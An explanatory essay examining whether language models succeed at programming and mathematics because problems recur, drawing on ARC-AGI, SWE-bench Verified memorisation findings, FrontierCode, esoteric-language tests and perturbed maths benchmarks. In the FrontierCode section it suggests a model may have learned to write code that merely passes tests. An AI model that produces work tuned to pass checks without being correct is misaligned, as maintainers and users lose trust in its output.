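# Does AI succeed at coding and mathematics because problems repeat, and does that success carry over to new science?

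## The argument and what it predicts

Large language models are computer programs trained on an enormous body of writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Since 2024 they have become very good at programming and mathematics. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams, among the results of 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

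The repetition argument is one explanation of that record, and it doubles as a forecast about science. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Problems in programming and mathematics recur in similar forms.
2. Language models succeed at them by exploiting the recurrence: they match a new problem to patterns absorbed in training.
3. Open-ended science needs facts and concepts that do not recur, because no existing text contains them.
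4. So the success in programming and mathematics will not carry over to open-ended science.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that models succeed at code and mathematics because problems recur. Problems could recur often in both fields while models succeeded for some other reason. The conclusion also requires recurrence to be more or less the only way models can succeed. If they have another way, it may also work in science.

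### Why training rewards recurrence

Training a language model starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the penalty. The penalty is about 4.6 when p = 0.01 and about 0.7 when p = 0.5.

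Suppose that learning a pattern, such as the usual way to loop over the lines of a file, raises p from 0.01 to 0.5 at one token. This reduces the loss by 3.9 each time the pattern occurs, so the total reduction is 3.9 million for a pattern that occurs a million times and 3.9 for one that occurs once. Because the number of parameters is limited, training favors patterns that recur.

This leaves open what form the absorbed pattern takes. A model can lower its penalty on sums by storing a great many sums or by acquiring the rule for carrying digits, and the rule is the better bargain if the sums vary enough. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, thinks that models usually end up with something short of the rule. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* he reports that language models without a calculator or code to run added numbers correctly only about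 70% of the time, and did better when the digits were common ones. The figure comes from older models. His general picture is of a database: training leaves behind millions of small text-processing programs, and the user's request retrieves one. (Companies now add a stage of training on answers that a computer has checked, which fits the picture less neatly.)

### Four kinds of novelty

Whether AI can cope with "new" problems depends heavily on what the speaker means by "new", which can be at least four different things.

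- A known problem with new numbers: which is heavier, ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers?
- A new combination of known methods, or recombination: a proof about whole numbers that joins a counting technique to one from probability, where nobody had joined them before.
- A new concept: Antoine Lavoisier's idea, in the 18th century, that air can enter into chemical compounds.
- A new empirical fact: lead gains weight when someone heats it slowly.

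The repetition argument is bold and easy to test when read as a claim about how models handle familiar problems with new numbers. Chollet reports that for some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that steel and feathers weigh the same even when the question gave different amounts, because the web is full of the trick version with one kilo of each. The model relied on surface repetition, giving the old answer because the wording was familiar. A model that gets past the wording may still rely on repetition of method, using a known technique to solve a problem that looks different.

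If the argument is that AI cannot combine known techniques in new ways, it predicts that much of research mathematics is out of AI's reach. If a model proved even one open conjecture through such a combination, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

The version about new concepts is much harder to refute. In *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*, Imperatrice (2026) attributes it to Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks current models cannot make the intellectual leap to a new idea. A proof of an old conjecture is not evidence against this version if the proof uses only old concepts.

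The argument is almost trivially true of new empirical facts, and it is just as true of people. A chemist who could only consult books would not have known the weight of heated lead either if no book mentioned it. For such facts, the interesting question is whether a model can choose a good experiment and learn from the result.

A defender of the argument can move from one of these versions to the next as results come in. When models handle new numbers, the defender can say the real test was recombination, and when models recombine, that the real test was new concepts. Each step may be reasonable on its own. But if the defender calls every success "pattern matching" after it happens, no result could count against the argument, and it predicts nothing. Defenders can avoid this by naming the kind of novelty before they look at the result.

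### Familiarity against complexity

Chollet's version of this argument is better than most because it could be proved wrong, and he has built tests for it. He writes that a model's ability to solve a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity." If so, a model might prove a hard theorem that is close to its training data and fail at a puzzle that a child could do. He says models have local generalization, meaning they can handle inputs slightly different from those they have seen. People have what he calls extreme generalization, and can deal with situations for which they have almost no data.

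His test, ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles on grids of colored cells. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes no more background knowledge than small children have, such as the notion of an object or simple counting. Between 2019 and 2025, ordinary language models grew about 50,000-fold, but their scores on the first version of the test rose only from 0% to around 10%. People score above 95%. This is good evidence for Chollet's claim as it applied to those models, because a vast increase in stored material improved their scores so little.

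In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet accepted this as the first sign of what he calls genuine fluid intelligence in a machine, though a very expensive one. He revised his claim to allow that models can recombine what they have learned, up to a point, if they search or adapt while they work on a problem rather than only retrieve.

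The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It consists of small computer games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. The July score came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Its success at hard mathematics and low score on simple games illustrate how a problem's familiarity can matter more than its complexity.

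It did not hold up well. OpenAI found that two settings tripled the score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories so the model could keep using them. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A good part of the failure had come from forgetting rather than unfamiliarity. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported that the next model scored 99.9% with similar memory features and 62.7% in the plainer setup the foundation uses to compare companies. With the memory features, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines. The top entry in ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table of scores, reached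 100% on November 17.

There are two ways to defend the familiarity claim. One is to argue contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions or their answers. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct color code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the test had given it only grids of digits and never mentioned ARC. They concluded that material from earlier versions of ARC was well represented in the model, and that a model can "overfit" a test whose hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, even if it has never seen the hidden ones. They also said they could not measure how much this helps. The same may have happened with ARC-AGI-3, which also has public games. The hypothesis is fair, but until someone can measure the effect, it is compatible with any score.

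The other way is to point to the test's limited scope. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it said at launch that a full score would not prove human-like general intelligence. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the foundation's next test, due in early 2027, is aimed at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. The claim under test has therefore moved from recombination to new concepts, though ARC Prize announced the change before anyone had taken the new test.

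### Posing a problem and solving one

A better reason to expect AI to have trouble in science is that someone must first specify the problem. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, divide scientific work into what they call the easy problem and the hard problem. In the easy problem, a scientist has already specified an input, an output and a way to score the output, and has collected many examples. The machine then searches for a function that scores well. Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence is an example. The hard problem is to arrive at such a specification, which means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it has to respect. Scientists go back and forth between the two because work on a solution often reveals that they had set the wrong problem.

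Oxygen is their clearest example. In 1986 Donald Rose and Pat Langley published a program, STAHLp, that in a sense discovers it. The program starts with the statements that mercury consists of mercury calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, and that the calx consists of mercury and a colorless gas. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals lost phlogiston when heated. STAHLp derives a contradiction from the two statements, looks for the repair that changes the fewest other statements, and adds oxygen to the first one.

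Lavoisier had no such tidy input. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could take part in a chemical combination, so they would not have accepted "oxygen" as a term in the equation. They did not routinely measure the air around a reaction, and some of the evidence even suggested that metals other than lead gained no weight. Lavoisier had to change what counted as chemistry before he had an equation to balance. Rose and Langley, who knew the outcome, had already built that change into their program's input.

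Battleday and Gershman think the hard problem arises in ordinary research as well as in scientific revolutions, since any first-year graduate student looking for something to work on faces it. Mathematicians face it too, which counts against the third premise of the repetition argument. New Savanna's *When AI Does Math and Code* (2026), a blog post that the AI model Claude wrote up from a conversation with the blog's owner, quotes the mathematician Lauren Williams from *The New York Times* on the steps of research. A mathematician finds a big question, divides it into smaller ones, answers those and proves the answers correct. Williams observed that AI had mostly been working on the last step. By Faisal's account, the organizers of the ARC Prize made a similar point in December 2026, saying that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalized them. If they are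 right, the distinction that matters is between setting a problem and solving it, and both mathematics and science involve both. The contrast between the two fields would then depend partly on how much of each consists of problems already set.

However, a lot of human discovery also looks like recombination. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field is about as new as concepts get, and Battleday and Gershman trace how he assembled it entirely from familiar pieces. Maxwell began with Michael Faraday's observations of magnetic lines of force and modeled magnetism as vortices spinning in a medium. Neighboring vortices would rub against each other, so he added small particles between them, borrowing the idea from the idle wheels that engineers put between gears. The particles then served as a model of electric current.

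Chollet goes further with his kaleidoscope hypothesis. He suggests that nearly everything in the world is a recombination of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning", and that no intelligence, however great, could handle a situation with no precedent at all. So "it only recombines" is a poor complaint against a machine, since it applies to Maxwell too. This reply does less to answer the hard problem. Maxwell also chose which analogies to trust, dropped the parts that failed, and widened the range of phenomena a step at a time, all without being given a score to maximize. Battleday and Gershman left open in 2024 whether language models can do this.

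### The rival explanation and how to tell the two apart

The main rival explanation is that AI does well wherever there is a quick and easy way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Programming and mathematics have such checks and much of empirical science does not, so AI could show the same pattern of success and failure even if problems never recurred.

A checker is any procedure that determines whether an answer is right. For a program, it is usually a test suite, which is a set of inputs with known correct outputs. A test suite takes seconds to run but can miss faults that the chosen inputs don't trigger. For a proof, the strictest checker is software such as Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, but it cannot confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician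 meant, so a person still has to read the statement. In empirical science, the checker is an experiment or an observation, which may take years and sometimes can't be done until a new instrument is built. Lavoisier, for example, needed new equipment to measure the densities of different gases.

If AI succeeds because problems repeat, its success rate should fall as problems get further from the training data, no matter how hard the answers are to check. If it succeeds because answers are easy to check, the rate should fall as checking gets harder, regardless of distance from the training data. Chollet and colleagues hold a third position, that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a task when the training data cover the subject and the task also gives a feedback signal that a machine can verify. The table shows where the predictions of the three positions differ. It labels success rates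 "high" or "low", though the real differences would be of degree.

| Type of problem | Repetition matters | Checking matters | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, cheap to check (routine code) | high | high | high |
| Unfamiliar, cheap to check (a game with hidden rules) | low | high | low |
| Familiar, costly to check (planning a standard clinical trial) | high | low | low |
| Unfamiliar, costly to check (explaining a disease of unknown cause) | low | low | low |

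Most of the famous successes in code are in the top row, and most of the worries about science are in the bottom row. Neither row can separate the effects of the two factors. Problem-posing can't either, because a good question is both hard to find in old texts and hard to score. The evidence has to come from the middle rows, or from experiments that vary one factor while holding the other constant.

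ARC-AGI-3 offers something close to such an experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the usual procedure. Zeng and colleagues kept the model's parameters the same but required it to write each game's rules as a program, test that program against everything it had observed so far, and only then plan its moves. The score rose to 95.35%. The games were as unfamiliar as before, so distance from the training data cannot explain the difference. Checking probably explains much of the gain, though the new procedure also organized the model's record of past moves and gave it a second, longer attempt at games it had played badly.

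The opposite experiment keeps the checker and changes the problem, for instance by altering the numbers in a known exercise or by using a programming language that few people write. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to estimate how unfamiliar a problem is, and one that looks new may have been in that data. Selective reporting can also make results hard to interpret. Where a checker can reject wrong answers automatically, a laboratory can try a thousand problems and announce only the five that worked, without saying how many it tried. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing what share of the attempted problems the model solved.

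## Software: how repetitive code is and what happens on unfamiliar tasks

Programmers often feel they are writing the same thing again, and the first premise of the repetition argument is true only if they are right. Software researchers measured this repetition long before language models wrote code. *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) begins with a thought experiment about a programmer whose broken keyboard can only copy and paste, but who can search all the code anyone has ever written. How much of a new program could that programmer put together?

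### Assembling a program from old pieces

Gabel and Su collected about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, 420 million lines in total, as a stand-in for all existing code. They cut each project into overlapping runs of tokens and looked for the same runs elsewhere in the collection. They counted a token as redundant if at least one run containing it appeared elsewhere.

The line `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))` has 11 tokens. It shares a run of eight tokens with `while (path[dlen] == '/') ++dlen;` in another project, from the bracket before `path` to the bracket after `'/'`. When redundancy is measured in runs of eight tokens, 8 of the line's 11 tokens are redundant.

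Gabel and Su counted once for exact matches and once ignoring the names programmers give to variables and functions, since two lines that differ only in calling something `sum` or `total` do the same job. The table gives the median project's redundancy for both counts, in that order.

| Length of run | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about 1 line) | 63.3% / 98.3% | 54.5% / 97.9% | 69.5% / 98.2% |
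| 20 tokens (about 3 lines) | 7.8% / 59.5% | 3.2% / 48.1% | 9.6% / 72.2% |
| 35 tokens (about 5 lines) | 4.1% / 14.8% | 0.9% / 9.8% | 3.9% / 23.0% |
| 120 tokens (about 17 lines) | 1.4% / 2.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 2.6% |

Apart from the names, somebody had already written nearly every individual line of code by 2010. For three-line passages, the result depends on how strict the comparison is. The share of Java code that counts as repeated rises from 72.2% to 99.2% if names are ignored and up to four of the 20 tokens may differ. Almost all 17-line passages are new.

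This supports the first premise for small pieces of code, but the premise is about problems, and solving a problem usually takes more than three lines. The programmer with the broken keyboard could paste in almost any line but would still have to decide which line comes next. Most of the work in writing a long program is this kind of recombination, and a machine that could only retrieve code could do little of it.

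However, the count misses problems that recur in different code. Two programmers who sort a list in different ways have solved the same problem, but their programs may not share a single long run of tokens. So problems probably recur more often than the bottom row of the table suggests, and no count of tokens can show how much more often.

Gabel and Su excluded copies of whole files, which are a large part of the code on the web. Colyer (2017), in *DéjàVu*, summarizes a study by Lopes and colleagues of 4.5 million projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The projects held more than 400 million files but only 85 million different ones, so about four in five were duplicates. The main reason is that programmers store other people's libraries (ready-made code for common jobs) alongside their own work. Unless the model's developer filters out the duplicates, a model is trained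 on many copies of a popular library and may memorize it. That helps the model use the library, but few people need an AI to reproduce the library's own code, which is already available.

### How predictable code is

A second way to measure repetition is to see how well a model can guess the next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is the average of the training penalty, −log p, over all tokens, with logarithms to base 2:

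H = −(1/n) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ)

Cross-entropy is measured here in bits. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a cross-entropy of 3 bits per token, equivalent to guessing among 2³ = 8 equally likely options. At 8 bits per token, it is equivalent to guessing among 2⁸ = 256.

By 2012, researchers had found that even simple models, which looked only at the previous few tokens, could predict Java and C far better than English. A larger share of code than of prose therefore follows patterns that a language model can learn.

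An average can hide large differences between tokens, though. Suppose a model gives four tokens in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/256. The penalties are 1, 1, 2 and 8 bits, which average 3. The first three tokens might be a bracket, a keyword and a semicolon, and the last might be the one decision the programmer had to think about. Code looks less predictable once researchers remove the punctuation and keywords. Calls to shared libraries stay predictable, because people open and close a file in much the same way whether they are writing a game or a payroll system.

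### A test that models had seen before

Code repeats a great deal on a small scale. The second premise, that models succeed because of this repetition, is harder to establish, and the best-known test of AI programming is badly suited to the question.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, a 2023 test built from faults that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers had since fixed. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. More than half of the 2,294 problems in the original test come from two projects. According to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 850 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, an algebra library. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review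 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Laboratories quoted scores on those 500 problems for the next year and a half. Then OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised everyone to stop. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out what was wrong with the remaining problems, OpenAI audited 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. Some tests required details missing from the problem description. In one case, a correct fix failed unless it included a function called `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole set, so a model working only from the descriptions would have struggled to score much above 84%.

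Some models had information about the problems that was not in the descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies about each problem. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem and its solution from the problem's ID number alone.

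Anyone who cites SWE-bench Verified as proof that models can reason about new code has to account for this memorization, which is surface repetition in its purest form. Its effect is easy to overstate, though, because OpenAI's audit shows that the scores were inflated but not by how much. OpenAI published striking examples without saying what share of the 500 problems the models remembered. If memory accounts for all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes, that is about 6 points on a test where the best models scored around 80%. Memory may also have helped with ordinary problems, where nobody would notice.

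### Would the maintainer accept it?

FrontierCode, a newer test, was designed to avoid both faults. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge, or accept into the project. Each spent over 40 hours per task, drawing on code they knew well and writing down what they would require before merging a change.

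A solution that misses any blocking requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all gets a score for quality. One check runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Another checks whether the change touched files it should have left alone. If a sound solution uses different names from those in the tests, a language model adapts the tests, so a solution should no longer lose points in a case like `get_annotation`.

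Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in version 2.0, released in October, the reference solution also differs from the change the project adopted in 80% of tasks. Memorizing a project's history therefore helps a model less than it did on SWE-bench Verified.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model when version 2.0 launched, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Since a blocked solution scores zero and no solution can score more than 100%, the share of solutions that cleared every blocker must be at least as high as the score, which means about half or more for Fable 5.2.

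The drop in scores between versions may not be the effect of unfamiliar work, because Cognition made several changes at once, any of which could have lowered them. Version 2.0 uses 55% more projects and 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a small function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program, which is a very familiar kind of programming. It kept sending the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines through the old route. The output is the same for now, but if somebody later changes where warnings go, part of each long warning will end up in the wrong place. The maintainer's rules blocked the model's change.

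If familiarity were all that mattered, a model should not fail here, because the general principle (don't assume that two outputs will always be the same) appears in many programming textbooks. The repetition argument could still explain the failure if the project's own conventions were unfamiliar, and Cognition finds that models have trouble with unwritten constraints. But it seems at least as likely that the model had learned to write code that passes tests, and an ordinary test can't detect this fault.

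### Languages that hardly anyone writes

Keeping the problems simple but changing the language to one the model has barely seen tests the second premise more directly. Programmers have invented many such languages as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which act on a row of cells that hold numbers: `+` adds one to the current cell, `>` and `<` move to a neighboring cell, `.` prints the character with the current cell's number, and square brackets mark a loop. The letter A has the number 65, so the program `++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.` prints it by adding 8 eight times and then adding 1. Whitespace programs consist entirely of invisible characters, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play.

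*EsoLang-Bench*, a test from March 2026, has 80 problems to solve in five obscure programming languages, for which training data are 5,000 to 100,000 times scarcer than for Python. Leading models scored about 90% on comparable problems in Python, but the best scored 3.8% across the five languages. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels, and none solved any problem in Whitespace, one of the five languages.

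*EsoLang-Bench* reports that including examples of solved problems in the prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.505). A difference at least that large would turn up about half the time even if examples had no effect. An earlier paper, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), was a little more encouraging. It tested four other obscure languages and found that models could write some correct code when they had documentation and a few examples. Accuracy rose a lot when the prompt included checked solutions to closely analogous problems. We would expect this if success depends on repetition, because the prompt supplied the familiar pattern that training had not.

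Taken alone, the March results are about the best evidence for the argument. Their one obvious weakness is that several of the languages are deliberately hard to use, and even people who know the rules of Brainfuck write it slowly. The drop from 90% to 3.8% is therefore due partly to the languages' unfamiliarity and partly to their difficulty.

The models might do better with feedback. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 2 of the 20 easy problems in Befunge-98, a language in which execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. When it could revise its code based on output from the interpreter (the program that runs the code), it solved 9.

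In June, Aman Sharma, Sushrut Thorat and Paras Chopra tested six coding agents, which can write files, run them and try again. According to Vaughan (2026), who blogs about coding agents, the test used four of the five languages, with 80 problems in each, six hidden tests per problem and at most three submissions. The gap between the best agent and the worst was 88.4 percentage points, so the best must have scored at least 88.4%, close to what models had managed in Python, and the worst at most 11.6%.

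*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the two strongest coding agents. In March, GPT-5.4 had scored no higher than 11.2% in any of the languages. Its training and the amount of Brainfuck on the web had not changed since then.

The agents' way of working had changed. *Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the leading agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code in the obscure language for them, a technique called metaprogramming. For example, the Python expression `'+' * 65 + '.'` produces 65 plus signs and a dot, which is a valid Brainfuck program for printing the letter A. With a few dozen rules of this kind, an agent can plan in Python and leave the tedious work of writing out the code to the computer.

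This result partly supports the repetition argument. The agents fell back on a language they knew, and building a translator is a known technique, so repetition of method explains much of their success. But success was expected to fall as problems moved away from the training data, and for the best agents it hardly did, because they found a way to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. That worked because each language has a short, complete set of rules and an interpreter that shows at once whether the translation is right. Someone studying a disease of unknown cause has neither a complete set of rules nor an immediate way to check an answer.

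The weaker agents fit the original argument much better. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that all six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so a buyer would have had little reason to prefer one to another. All six could also run code, which suggests that being able to check their work easily is not enough by itself. Some systems that score well on familiar work do seem to depend on that familiarity, and an ordinary test won't show which ones.

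### Factoring a 270-digit number

While the obscure languages made simple problems unfamiliar, two records from September 2026 involve a very hard result obtained with familiar methods.

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Researchers test its strength by trying to factor a published list of challenge numbers. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 using Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number, which has 270 digits, on September 19 using Claude.

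The basic idea of factoring with squares is centuries old. For example, 8,051 equals 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), so its factors are 83 and 97. For very large numbers, the best methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. Most of the work consists of a vast number of small searches that can run in parallel, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well. The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines.

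The models can't have memorized the answer, since nobody knew the factors. Nearly everything else was available to them in advance, including the mathematics, the software, and many examples of other programs that people had moved to GPUs. The method repeated a great deal of earlier work, so it would be fair to call this adaptation. It still broke a record that had stood for six years, although a lack of interest or spare computers, rather than the difficulty of the task, may explain some of that time.

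The case doesn't show whether AI succeeds because problems repeat or because answers are easy to check, since anyone can confirm the factors with one multiplication. It also doesn't show that an agent would have thought of the project, because Lu and Weis worked for companies with agents to try out and computers to run them on. But it does weaken the argument that a result built from old parts won't matter. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys.

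## Known mathematics problems with the details changed

The tests in obscure programming languages kept the problem simple and changed the language it had to be solved in. In mathematics, researchers can run a finer experiment by changing one detail of a question that a model answers correctly and checking whether it still gets the answer right. A model that had only memorized the old answer should do worse after the change, while the result for a model that had learned a method depends on whether the method still applies.

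The table shows three such changes to a problem about a round table. The original problem and the version with a changed condition come from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The two rows between them illustrate milder changes.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit at a round table. A host picks three at random to give a talk. How likely is it that the three sit side by side? | 1/12 |
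| New numbers | The same, with twelve people at the table | 3/55 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus "Two of the ten wear glasses" | 1/12 |
| Changed condition | The host also picks the order of the three speakers. How likely is it that the first sits next to the second, and the second next to the third? | 1/36 |

There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. In 10 of them the three sit side by side, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the original answer is 10/120. With twelve people it is 12/220. In the last version, three neighbors can speak in six orders, but only two of those put the middle person second, so the probability is a third of what it was.

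A model that answers 1/12 for twelve people is almost certainly repeating the memorized answer to the original problem, which is surface repetition. Any other wrong answer could be an arithmetic slip, so the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. If mentioning the glasses changes a model's answer, the model is probably treating words as cues for operations. That failure is a little weaker as evidence against the model, because textbook problems seldom include pointless details and a sensible reader might assume that every number matters. If a model answers 1/12 to the last version, it has applied the usual method where it no longer fits. But the last version is also harder, and a model may fail at it because it isn't good enough at mathematics.

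A model that gets all three right may still have only repeated known methods, since standard textbook counting solves every problem in the table.

### School arithmetic

The best-known experiment of this kind used GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models on these sets, from small open models to OpenAI's o1-preview.

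For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop from the original to the altered questions was larger for small models such as Gemma 2 9B and negligible for GPT-4o. Contamination could explain this pattern, although the original questions may also have been slightly easier.

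Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on how much each model's score varied from set to set. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. They argued that a pupil who really understood the mathematics would not vary like this. That seems too strict, because gaps of this size are no sign of anything worse than ordinary carelessness. Suppose a pupil has an 80% chance of getting any question right, whatever numbers it contains. On sets of 100 questions, the standard deviation of the pupil's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best of 50 sets will typically beat the worst by about 18 points.

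Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small, which doesn't affect the total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions like this one, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same question, without the irrelevant detail, generally didn't help.

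This supports the repetition argument. In school problems, "but five of them" nearly always introduces something to subtract, and the models subtracted here too. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduce steps from their training data.

Their conclusion was about the models of 2024, and the effect has since shrunk. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added increasing amounts of distracting text to the same 100 problems. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, but that of the newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that new names and numbers lowered the scores of three open models by 4.6 points (Qwen2.5), 1.8 points (Gemma 3) and 0.7 points (Llama 3.1). With only 100 templates, such a test can rule out a large benefit from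 having seen the old questions but not a small one. None of these models is among today's best, so a heavy reliance on recall in school arithmetic should have been easy to see in their results.

### Competition problems

Memory can help more on harder problems, because a model that can't work out the answer may still have seen it. The Putnam is an annual mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collected 522 of its problems and used programs to generate altered versions of 100 of them.

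A 2011 Putnam problem asks how many points on a grid with coordinates from 0 to 2011 can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. The altered version rewords the question, renames the variables and replaces 2011 with 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. Both answers are 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate, so anyone who has solved the first problem can solve the second in seconds.

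All 19 models did worse on the altered problems, though for eight of them the margins of error overlapped. o1-preview did best, solving 41.9% of the full set. The size of its drop is unclear because the paper reports 19.6 points, nearly half its score, in the abstract and 17% in the results section.

Gulati and colleagues also contaminated a model on purpose, by training it on the original problems until it stopped improving. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 23% to 80%, but on the altered ones only from 12% to 33%. Of the 100 altered problems, 63 differ from the originals only in their letters and wording, so the old answer is still right. A model that scores 33% must have missed at least 30 of those. What it had stored was evidently of little use once the wording changed. (The smaller rise, from 12% to 33%, is hard to interpret. The model may have picked up some method, or it may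 have recognized a few old problems under new letters.)

*MATH-Perturb* is more informative because it separates changes that leave the original method working from changes that break it. Huang and colleagues had 12 doctoral students write two versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions. Each problem got one version with each kind of change, and the students changed as little as possible. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each of five of the 18 models tested.

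| Model | Original | Changed, old method works | Changed, old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath, the weakest of the five, is an example of plain recall. The MATH collection has separate problems for training and testing models. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. After the milder change, it solved 7.3% of the training problems and 7.8% of the test problems, so it no longer did better on the training problems.

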